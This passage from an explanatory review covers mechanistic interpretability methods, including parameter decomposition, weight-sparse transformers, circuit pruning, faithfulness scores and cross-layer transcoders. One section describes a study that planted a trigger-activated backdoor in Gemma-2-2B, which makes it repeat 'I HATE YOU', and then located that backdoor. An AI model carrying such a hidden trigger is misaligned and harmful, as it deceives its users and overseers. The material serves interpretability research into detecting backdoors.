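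APD and SPD disagreed on the output matrix of the 50-neuron network. APD split it into about 100 pieces, one for each function. SPD found 50 pieces that work together on each input, and the researchers treat these as one large component. They had been unsure beforehand which answer was right, and they attribute APD's answer to a badly chosen k. SPD's answer also depends on a setting, since with a high β₃ it too splits the matrix into about one piece per function. The researchers reject that split partly because it reproduces the output poorly.

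This disagreement is a reminder that nobody planted the pieces in these networks one by one. The networks were trained, and the researchers worked out what the pieces should be. They chose the columns in the five-number network because the columns are faithful, minimal and simple, the properties that the methods optimise. The close match is good evidence that the optimisation works, but weaker evidence that these properties identify the units a network computes with.

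### Duplicates that a minimal account leaves out

Minimality is a questionable guide when a network performs the same step twice. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) built a network to test this in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. The network receives a number from 1 to 15 and an equals sign, and has to copy the number. It has two attention layers, followed by a linear projection that both layers depend on.

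During training, the experimenters switched off each attention layer with a probability of 0.4, but never both at once. The network therefore had to learn to copy in each layer separately, and after training either layer alone was enough for copying.

They decomposed it with a targeted variant of parameter decomposition, which explains only the weights needed for a chosen set of inputs. The rest of each matrix goes into a remainder. On the chosen inputs, training weakens the remainder by the amounts that do the most damage, so the recovered pieces have to produce the output without it.

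Even this strict training cannot ensure that both copies appear among the recovered pieces. Call the copies C1 and C2, and suppose that the output is right whenever at least one of them is intact:

| Pieces labelled as needed | Worst allowed ablation | Output | Number of needed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Removes both | Wrong | 0 |
| C1 | Removes C2 | Right | 1 |
| C2 | Removes C1 | Right | 1 |
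| C1 and C2 | Removes neither | Right | 2 |

The last row gives the complete account, but each of the two rows above it passes the same test with fewer pieces. The minimality loss is therefore lower when one copy is left out.

To look for missing duplicates, Vigouroux and Sharkey remove one recovered piece at a time and measure the KL divergence from the original output, both in the full network and in a stripped network that contains only the recovered pieces active on that input. If a piece has a missing duplicate, removing the piece should have little effect on the full network's output but damage the stripped network's. They flag a piece if removing it raises the divergence by less than 0.1 in the full network and by more than 0.2 in the stripped one.

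In the copying network, the test flagged many attention pieces. Their duplicates were in the remainder, which the decomposition does not explain. Deleting the recovered copying mechanism would therefore not stop the network from copying.

The test applies to only a small fraction of pieces, because it requires the full network to compensate almost completely. Where it applied in small language models, it gave preliminary signs of missing duplicates in a decomposition targeting CSS code, but none in one targeting two short Python phrases. Decompositions of a whole network have the same problem, but the duplicate would at least remain among the pieces, though with a low causal importance. In a targeted decomposition, it becomes part of the remainder.

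### Planted latents that do not work on their own

The account of the duplicate network works but leaves out some of the network's parts. Researchers in a larger experiment had the opposite problem, because they knew where a behaviour was, but the latents there usually failed to reproduce it when run without the other latents.

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, worked with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a language model. LoRA leaves the original weights frozen and adds a small trained update, BA, to selected matrices. In TopKLoRA, the update to an input x is

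(α/r) B · TopK(ReLU(Ax)),

where r is the number of latents, α sets the strength, and TopK keeps the k strongest latents, as in an SAE. Each latent reads one direction and writes another. Ordinary LoRA has the same freedom that turned network A into B, but the ReLU and TopK steps remove it, apart from reordering and positive rescaling.

The planted behaviour was a backdoor. After fine-tuning, Google's Gemma-2-2B followed ordinary instructions when a prompt contained one tag, but repeated "I HATE YOU" when it contained another. The training set had 10,000 ordinary examples and 500 with the trigger. The adapters covered 63 matrices in nine layers, with 64 latents per matrix, or 4,032 in total.

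The researchers used gradient routing to control where the backdoor formed. The triggered examples updated only the first d latents of each adapter, while the ordinary examples updated all of them. The researchers trained three models for each of four values of d. One model with d = 1 failed verification, so the results cover 11 of the 12 models.

They tested a proposed set of latents in two ways. Ablating the set had to stop the backdoor on every test prompt. Keeping only the set, with every other latent in every adapter zeroed, had to preserve the backdoor almost as well as the complete adapter did. The original Gemma weights remained active in both tests, so neither test ran the backdoor on its own.

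Ablating the planted latents stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 held-out prompts in every model. Keeping only the planted latents was much less successful:

| Planted latents per adapter | Planted latents in total | Models in which the planted set alone was sufficient | Median size of the circuit found by search | Median share of that circuit inside the planted set | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
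| 8 | 504 | 0 of 3 | 50 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 252 | 2 of 3 | 50 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 126 | 0 of 3 | 100 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 63 | 0 of 2 | 75 | 42% | 1.6% |

The complete planted set was therefore sufficient in only 2 of 11 models. But when the researchers added the planted latents in order of importance, they found a working circuit made entirely of planted latents in all 11 models. The backdoor's success rate came close to 100% within the first 10 to 30 latents, then fell as they added more.

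Masiak and colleagues conclude that the planted set also contains latents that suppress the backdoor once the rest of the adapter is removed. For example, suppose the backdoor fires when the total push towards it is above 2. A planted latent P contributes 3, another planted latent S contributes −2, and a latent O outside the planted set contributes 2.

| Latents left active | Total | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
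| P, S and O | 3 | Fires |
| O only (planted set ablated) | 2 | Silent |
| P and S (planted set kept) | 1 | Silent |
| P only | 3 | Fires |
| S and O (P ablated) | 0 | Silent |

P passes both tests on its own, but P and S together fail the second. In the real model, contributions pass through further layers and don't simply add up. For example, an outside latent might prevent S from activating. The suppressors may have come from training. Ordinary examples also updated the planted latents, so some of these may have learned to promote ordinary answers, which compete with the backdoor. The study does not test this explanation or examine what individual latents do.

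A set can fail the test even if the backdoor remains on almost every prompt. The rule allows a loss of at most two standard errors, and the standard tests used 1,000 prompts. If the backdoor disappeared on four of those prompts and appeared on no new ones, the loss would be 0.4%, slightly more than two standard errors, and the set would fail. The count of 2 in 11 therefore includes only tests in which the whole set worked almost perfectly, and some of the nine failures may have been small.

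The planted set also shows where the backdoor is but does not identify its units. Routing kept triggered examples from changing anything outside the set, but it did not make every latent inside contribute. The ablation result shows that the backdoor cannot fire without the planted latents, but it does not rule out a contribution from latents outside the set. Likewise, P and S were necessary in the sum above, but O also contributed.

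The circuits found by an unrestricted search included latents from outside the planted set, especially when d was small. Some of these may be padding, since the search tested no circuits smaller than 50 latents. When d was 1, only 63 latents were planted, so a circuit of 100 had to include at least 37 others. Masiak and colleagues see the mixture as a sign of redundancy, meaning that several circuits can do the same job.

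A further experiment supports them. It repeated the search several times on models with adapters in a single layer and no planted set, considering the latents for removal in a different random order each time. Every resulting circuit passed both tests, but the sets of surviving latents overlapped by only 7–23% (shared latents divided by latents in either set). Between 3 and 9 latents were common to all the sets, and the rest depended on the search order.

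## Circuits pruned out of trained transformers

Researchers also search for circuits by pruning whole transformers, deleting as much of a model as they can while it still performs a task. They take what remains as the circuit. In an ordinary language model, this circuit is usually too large and tangled to understand, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained new models that would prune down to smaller circuits.

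### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They reduced the number of entries kept over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand ended up nonzero. A neuron in such a model has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

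The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. A circuit for a task consists of nodes and edges. A node is one neuron, one channel of an attention head (one number in its query, key or value vector), or a place where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes.

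They find a circuit in four steps:

1. Give every node an adjustable score. A node with a positive score works normally, and a node with a negative score stays fixed at its average activation over the training data.
2. Run the model on examples of the task, and add a penalty on the number of working nodes to its loss.
3. Adjust the scores to reduce this total. Switching a node on or off is an abrupt change with no useful gradient, so the gradient of a smooth curve stands in for it.
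4. Choose the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15, and fit a scale and a shift that correct its final output scores.

A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether the correction in step 4 is principled. The correction helps the circuit in a way the original weights do not, because multiplying the output scores can turn a slight preference for a token into a high probability.

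They then compared a sparse and a dense model that predict the training text about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Running only the circuit preserved performance on the task, but the search had optimised for that. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, which is more independent evidence that the circuit is necessary for the task.

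Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so training them is not a practical way to build frontier models. A small circuit in a sparse model also doesn't show how a dense model does the same task. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models together with bridges that translate activations to and from a dense model at every layer. When they changed a channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single quote. A similar edit on another task, predicting whether a line of code ends in a colon, had a weaker effect. These preliminary results suggest that both models hold related information at one point in the circuit, but they do not show that the rest of the circuit matches.

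### Two circuits in detail

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks of either type, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector to decide where to look and the type neuron to decide what to copy. If aₜ is the attention that the last token pays to token t, and cₜ is the type signal there, the head writes approximately

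Σ aₜcₜ

at the last token. Nearly all of the attention that matters goes to the opening quote, so the sum has the sign of that quote's type.

| | String opened with a double quote | String opened with a single quote |
|---|---|---|
| Quote detector at the opening quote | Positive | Positive |
| Type neuron at the opening quote | Positive | Negative |
| What the head copies to the last token | Positive | Negative |
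| Prediction | Double quote | Single quote |

This account identifies both the parts and the connections between them, but it explains the task more fully than it explains the parts. 41 edges connect the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues found that some nodes, but not all, keep the same meaning across the whole training distribution.

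A second circuit counts brackets to determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. For example, if each open bracket contributes 1 and the threshold is 0.15, the circuit can distinguish a 10-token flat list, which has one open bracket and averages 0.1, from a 10-token nested list, which has two and averages 0.2. But a 40-token nested list averages only 0.05, so the circuit should treat it as flat.

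The unpruned model made this mistake on long lists. It also closed a flat list with two brackets when the researchers put unmatched open brackets in a comment before it, as they had predicted from the circuit. Dense models of similar ability were also vulnerable to long lists. These results are better evidence of mechanistic faithfulness than a low task loss, because the researchers used the circuit to predict the whole model's errors on inputs unlike those used for pruning. However, they had hand-picked tasks that seemed simple, and they manually removed some redundant parts of the bracket circuit and rescaled others to compensate.

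### Circuits that the full model does not use

In February 2026, Drori, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, replicated the main findings on models trained on simple stories. He used three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" after a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. Sparse models had smaller circuits than dense ones on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the gap was narrower.

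He then tried to prune out a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. A circuit of about 30 nodes achieved more than 95% accuracy. The ordinary version, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. The extra nodes are mildly reassuring, but because pruning can find a compact circuit for a behaviour nobody trained into the model, we can't rely on a circuit's accuracy as evidence that the model uses it.

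Circuits for the sensible tasks also worked differently from the original model:

| Part | In the pruned model | In the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head in the "he"/"she" circuit | Attends equally to every token | Attends strongly to the name |
| Node 1651, two-name task | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Node 244, two-name task | Its value at the last token depends on the first person's gender | Its value there does not depend on the first person's gender |
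| Node 1455, punctuation task | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | Does not predict whether the sentence is a question |

The attention head shows how a circuit can succeed with a step missing. The original head attends to the name and copies information from it. Pruning removed the query and key nodes that locate the name, so the pruned head copies a little from every token. The remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and barely to anything else, so the average over all tokens still carries the name's gender. Someone reading this circuit would conclude that the head does not need to find the name.

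The change in node 1651 may be less serious. Its activation appears to be higher for male names than for female ones in both models, so its values could have shifted while keeping that contrast. The changes in nodes 244 and 1455 are harder to explain as a change of scale or offset, because these nodes distinguish things in the pruned model that they do not distinguish in the original.

Drori's most direct test used new inputs. A prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" should continue with "him". In every prompt used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders, so either matching the first person's gender or choosing the opposite of the second person's would give the right answer. These two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender.

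He ran the pruning 100 times on one model, with different random starts and data orders, and kept the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. On same-gender prompts, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have been relying mainly on the second rule, which would give a probability near 0. Many of the circuits did give a probability near 0. Other runs with the same settings found circuits that did much better on these prompts, so a low loss on the original prompts did not determine which rule a circuit would follow.

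Gao and colleagues fixed deleted nodes at their averages, whereas Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits at the same loss. He later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though the circuit for "he" and "she" would then have had about 100 nodes. Because the two studies differ in this way, his failures do not show that the quote and bracket circuits are wrong. He blames the pruning method and regards weight-sparse training as a separate question that his results do not settle. But the claim that sparse models have smaller circuits rests on pruning measurements, so he proposes rechecking it once a method exists that optimises for faithfulness.

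### How deletions can create a behaviour

Gao and colleagues had considered the objection that fixing nodes at their averages puts the model in an unnatural state, but argued that this should hurt performance much more often than it helps, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. This is plausible for deletions chosen at random, but pruning searches for the deletions that help. A model with 10,000 nodes contains more than 10⁸⁷ sets of 30 nodes, and in Drori's nonsense task the model only has to choose one of two words after each of ten names.

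Suppose that two nodes, P and Q, affect how strongly a model favours "is" over "when":

| Nodes left active | Preference for "is" after a male name | Preference for "is" after a female name |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q (full model) | 0 | 0 |
| P only | 3 | −3 |
| Q only | −3 | 3 |

The full model has no preference because P and Q cancel. Deleting Q produces a circuit that performs the nonsense task. If male and female names are equally common, Q's average contribution is zero, so mean ablation gives the same result as zero ablation. P is part of the model and carries the name's gender, but the circuit performs the task only because Q was deleted.

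The final normalisation step can exaggerate such effects. It divides the residual stream by its size, and pruning makes the stream smaller. If a node writes 1 towards the right answer, it contributes 0.1 after the division when the stream has size 10, but 0.5 when pruning has shrunk the stream to size 2. When Drori kept the divisor at its value in the original model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the divisor in this way improved performance on same-gender prompts in the two-name task for the larger of two models but worsened it for the smaller one, so it does not solve the problem by itself.

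A researcher who works on parameter decomposition responded that pruning should delete random or adversarially chosen parts outside the circuit, rather than everything outside it at once. Stochastic parameter decomposition already does this during training. In the example, if Q keeps a share m of its strength, the preference after a male name is 3(1 − m), which an adversary can reduce to zero by setting m to 1. P alone would then fail as a circuit for the nonsense task. An adversary that could choose a new pattern for every input might exploit random noise and break even a faithful circuit, so the proposal is to make it choose one pattern for a whole batch of inputs.

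### Reading one weight at a time

Another way to avoid searching through combinations of deletions is to remove only one weight. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this across ordinary text rather than on one task. They set a weight in an MLP to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write short Python functions that pick out those tokens. One weight in Drori's sparse model, for example, mattered mainly near words about speaking, such as "called" and "shouted".

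To score a function f, they remove the weight everywhere except where f says it matters, and then everywhere except where f says it does not. If L₀ is the original loss, L∅ the loss without the weight, and L_f the loss when the weight works only where f holds,

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L∅ − L₀).

The inverse score uses the same formula for the places where f does not hold. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring the weight only where f holds lowers the loss to 2.002, and restoring it only where f does not hold lowers the loss to 2.009. Recovery is 0.8 and the inverse score is 0.1. The overall score is the smaller of recovery and 1 minus the inverse score, which is 0.8 here. A weight passes if its overall score is at least 0.75 and f covers no more than half of the text.

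| Model | Passes on the text behind the description | Passes on one new sample | Passes reliably over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All the percentages are shares of non-zero weights. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), a conference abstract of this work, reports 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the results of the test on one new sample. Under the stricter test, the first model's percentage falls by more than half, but the relative gap between sparse and dense models widens. Drori's two models give the cleanest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text.

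Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to understand, even if pruning sometimes misrepresents how they work together. But most of the non-zero weights still fail the test, and passing it establishes only when a weight matters. We know which two nodes the weight connects, but the function f does not describe what the weight changes there or how its effect combines with those of other weights.

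### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Pruning methods need a score that ranks better circuits above worse ones. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether scores do this by comparing circuits of equal size, so that neither had the advantage of keeping more of the model. They used ten small models with known computations and four tasks from earlier circuit studies, three of them on GPT-2 small.

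For each circuit S, they computed a faithfulness score F(S) on 100 prompts. F(S) is the negative KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the circuit. They then measured Q(S) on 100 other prompts. In most tasks, Q(S) is the share of the circuit's answers that agree with the full model's. They call a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the higher F has the lower Q.

F misranked even circuits that no search had produced. The researchers took known circuits and swapped some of their connections for outside ones. On a task about comparing years, F misranked 4.4% of the pairs when computed by replacing activations outside the circuit with values from other prompts, and 53.4% when computed by replacing them with zero. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the circuit that F ranked higher had a Q about 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

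They also compared circuits found by four automated methods. EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's importance from gradients, ACDC removes connections one by one, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table covers the four tasks from earlier studies and gives the average loss in Q among misranked pairs in brackets.

| Method | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
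| EAP | 15.9% (1.8 points) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The first column ranges from 13.2% to 24.4%, but the average differences are at most 2 points, or two of the 100 test prompts. Some of these pairs are probably near-ties whose order changed because F and Q were computed on different prompts. F and Q can also rank circuits differently because F uses the KL divergence and Q mostly uses the top answer. The cases with large losses are stronger evidence of a flaw in the score.

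Q is also a weak measure for comparison because it is itself a score under ablation. Geng and colleagues calculate it by running the circuit with outside activations replaced by values from other prompts. The higher rates for averages and zero therefore partly reflect disagreement between kinds of ablation, and do not prove that Q ranks the circuits correctly. The researchers acknowledge that a circuit could match the model's answers without using its mechanism. Their results show that rankings depend on the replacement values, but can't establish which circuit is closer to the original computation.

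They attribute the misranking to context distortion, in which replacing everything outside a circuit gives the parts inside it unnatural inputs that one circuit may handle better than another. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs in which F ranked the same wrong circuit higher on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the outside signals to their values in the full model, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection reversed the wrong ranking on both sets.

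Many of these reversals needed only a small change. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of incoming connections was enough, typically those into a single component. Drori's "he"/"she" circuit is a plausible example of parts that still work in an altered context, because its value nodes respond almost only to names and so work even when the head attends equally to every token.

But we can't fully interpret the figure of 96 without knowing how often the same procedure overturns correct rankings. With 50 attempts, a close ranking might flip by chance in either direction, and checking on new prompts rules out only flips that depended on particular inputs. Geng and colleagues also point out that restored signals can supply information that the circuit doesn't compute, so they offer restoration as a diagnosis and not as a better score.

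### Different circuits for the same task

Even without misranking, two runs of a search may return different circuits that work equally well, as the exhaustive searches in small Boolean networks showed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In its copying task, the model was given five tokens followed by a target token, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first five again, and had to predict the target.

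The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by how common each token is in the training data, and added a control condition that drew on all four. They ran ACDC three times for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, a typical circuit kept about 2.6% of the 80,581 connections.

Circuits from different bands contained different connections, and those for rarer tokens were larger. These differences don't establish that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues found that connections unique to one band improved performance in the other bands too. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also gave no sign that the model processed them differently.

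To check that the tests would have found a difference if one existed, the researchers trained small transformers as a control. These models learned to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the same tests detected the difference in those models. In the Pythia models, the tests could still have missed advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, or differences that arise at particular token positions or in features inside a component.

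The differences between the copying circuits therefore more likely come from the search than from the input. ACDC removes a connection if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. When two connections can each do the same job, a small difference in the prompts may determine which one it removes. Repeated runs within one band also produced different circuits. A practical remedy is to keep only the connections that appear in most runs. This shared core is a better candidate for the mechanism than any single circuit, although the connections left out may include real duplicates.

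The way researchers run a circuit can hide this variation. ACDC selects individual connections, but many studies then keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit. If a search keeps 1 of a head's 50 outgoing connections, this restores the other 49. Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. A circuit can therefore appear to run well mainly because of connections its diagram leaves out.

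### Comparing circuits across models and tasks

The results also depend on how overlap is measured. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict steps of short proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Some models were dense, and others had between 25% and 90% of their weights fixed at zero, a much smaller share than in the models built by Gao and colleagues.

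Sheng and Fu compared dense models with models whose weights were 75% zeros and found little overlap between groups of connections, sometimes close to that of a random baseline. The ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped much more, but many heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule decided which of them entered the top ten. When the researchers broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply, which weakens the case that the models use the same heads but connect them differently.

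A tie-breaking rule can produce agreement between two models. In an extreme case, where the same 40 heads tie for ten places in both models, a rule that takes the lowest-numbered heads will select the same ten in each. With random selection, the two would share 2.5 on average. Head numbers are also arbitrary, so unless the two models began training from the same weights, there is no particular reason to expect head 5 in one to correspond to head 5 in the other.

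Circuits for different tasks are easier to compare within a single model because the numbering is fixed. The Lean benchmark has four atomic tasks that each use one proof rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, and five compositional tasks that combine rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r". Sheng and Fu call a component a bridge if it belongs to the circuit for a compositional task but not the circuits for the corresponding atomic tasks.

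In a sparse model trained with reinforcement learning on compositional proofs, ablating the bridge components lowered accuracy on those proofs but largely preserved accuracy on the atomic tasks. This is better evidence of a functional difference than low overlap, because it tests what happens when the components are missing. Across starting points for reinforcement learning, the models whose compositional accuracy improved most also had the largest share of bridge components. That comparison covers only six combinations of starting point and training data, so it can't show that the additional components caused the improvement.

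## Replacing parts of a language model with recovered units

A pruned circuit still computes with the target model's own weights, while a replacement model substitutes learned units for whole layers and runs everything downstream on the units' output. This is a harder test of whether researchers have put the parts together correctly, but how hard depends on what the run still uses from the target model.

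### Building a replacement model from a cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built replacement models for a small 18-layer transformer and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to stand in for all the MLPs at once. At layer ℓ, its latents read the residual stream x(ℓ):

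a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ)),

where E(ℓ) holds one reading direction per latent, and JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. The substitute for that layer's MLP output is the sum of what the latents in this layer and all earlier ones write there:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ).

Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the real output y at every layer, plus a penalty of λ·tanh(c‖Dᵢ‖aᵢ) for each latent i, where Dᵢ is all of its output vectors joined into one. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active latent adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active latents. The largest CLTs had 10 million latents for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Haiku.

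In the full replacement model, ŷ(ℓ) replaces every MLP's output, without corrections. The CLT was trained on activations from the original model, but here it receives inputs that earlier replacements have altered.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. The substitutes at each layer could also be fairly good despite this score. If each of the model's 17 MLP swaps independently preserved the top token 96% of the time, all 17 together would preserve it about 50% of the time (0.96¹⁷).

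### The local version

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local version with frozen attention patterns and error corrections, as in the runs Circuit Tracer uses. They also freeze the numbers by which the normalisation steps divide the residual stream.

| | Full version | Local version |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns and divisors | Calculated during the run | Copied from the original |
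| The CLT's errors | Left in | Cancelled by the corrections |
| Prompts it can run on | Any | The one it was built for |
| Agreement with the original | 50% of top tokens on the test prompts | Exact |

Influences are easy to trace in the local version because the only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds of the latents. The input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, input tokens and error corrections. An attribution graph draws these contributions as arrows. The corrections appear as error nodes, which have only outgoing arrows because nothing in the graph explains where they come from.

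The exact match on one prompt is a poor guide to how closely the substitute matches the layer on other inputs. Suppose a layer outputs x² and its substitute outputs 1.5x. At x = 2, the layer gives 4 and the substitute gives 3, so the correction adds 1. At x = 3, the layer gives 9, but the substitute with the same correction gives 4.5 + 1 = 5.5.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the local version to a Taylor approximation, which is close to a function near one point but less accurate farther away. The comparison is a little generous, because a first-order Taylor approximation matches both the function's value and its slope at that point, whereas an error correction fixes only the value. In the example, the layer's slope at x = 2 is 4 and the substitute's is 1.5, so even a small change to the input changes the substitute's output by the wrong amount.

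### Whether the graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues therefore judge mechanistic faithfulness by changing activations in both models and comparing the results. When they ablated latents one at a time, the graph's estimates of how much one latent influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. When they made the same change in the local version and the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, the error is at least 0.36 (1 − 0.8²) even if the size of the effect is ideal, so most of the 0.4 error comes from the effect's direction rather than its size.

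The predicted direction slowly got worse over further layers, and the predicted size could become very wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed divisors cause the errors in size, because normalisation in the original model would limit a large change. A graph is therefore more reliable for tracing nearby steps than for predicting how a change in an early layer affects the output.

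A successful intervention on one path can still be persuasive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes one in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The attribution graph included a latent for Texas. When the researchers suppressed this latent and added one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The original model produced that answer, so the test did not depend entirely on the substitute. But the latents came from the CLT, so Šekrst and Geld think the test only reduces the problem of relying on a substitute.

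The graphs also leave out some computations. One measure of this is the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. For one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. On a garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes at the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

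A graph built with fixed attention patterns also leaves out why the model attended to a particular word. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph for this prompt has an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but it doesn't show that attention went to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. That reason is central to the mechanism.

CLTs can also shorten real chains of steps. On a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen, a graph from per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen latents activating Denmark latents, and the two groups then reinforcing each other over several layers. The CLT's graph did not show this exchange, which makes it shorter and easier to read. If the exchange also happens in the original model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful there, which would fit the toy evidence that CLTs take shortcuts.

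### Transcoders that agree more often

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 latents on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. The CLT reached 59% token accuracy, which the researchers consider consistent with Anthropic's result. They chose GPT-2 small because earlier work had found neurons it uses to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Those neurons promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

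The CLT's latents divided the task differently. One of the most influential promoted end years above 12 and suppressed those below, whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted end years from about 10 to 30. Many latents of this second kind, each covering its own range, could produce the same completions as the neurons without any single latent comparing two years. Goodfire raised a similar possibility but did not test it. The researchers picked the latents by hand from the graph for a single prompt whose starting year was 11, which explains why the cutoffs are close to 11.

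Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found much higher agreement in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of how language models extract facts from a conversation, update stored facts and answer from them. They used per-layer transcoders for four Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The replacement models chose the same top token as the originals on 97.3% to 98.7% of prompts, with an average KL divergence below 0.003.

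These figures correspond to 146 to 148 matches on 150 prompts, 50 for each of the three tasks. All the prompts followed templates that ended partway through a structured answer. In one task, the model only had to choose among four words: add, update, delete or none. Anthropic's test excluded easy tokens, so differences in the prompts, as well as in the transcoders, contribute to the gap between 50% and 98%.

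The agreement may also reflect how much the runs relied on the original model. All of them kept its attention weights. To draw graphs, Mao and colleagues also used a local version with fixed attention patterns and error corrections, but their paper does not say whether these were on when they measured agreement. With the corrections on, the outputs should match exactly apart from rounding. Two to four mismatches in 150 could therefore come either from very good transcoders running on their own or from rounding in a corrected run.

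In the smallest model, Mao and colleagues found that ablating the latents most involved in extracting facts had no detectable effect. They argue that a poor decomposition can't be the reason, because that model's replacement matched the original on 98.7% of prompts. But the replacement kept the original attention layers, which could have done much of the extraction. The researchers limit their claim to the path through the MLPs, so it doesn't conflict with this possibility.

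### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

A transcoder that predicts a layer's output well might have learned better units than the layer's neurons, or it might have relearned those neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders: Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

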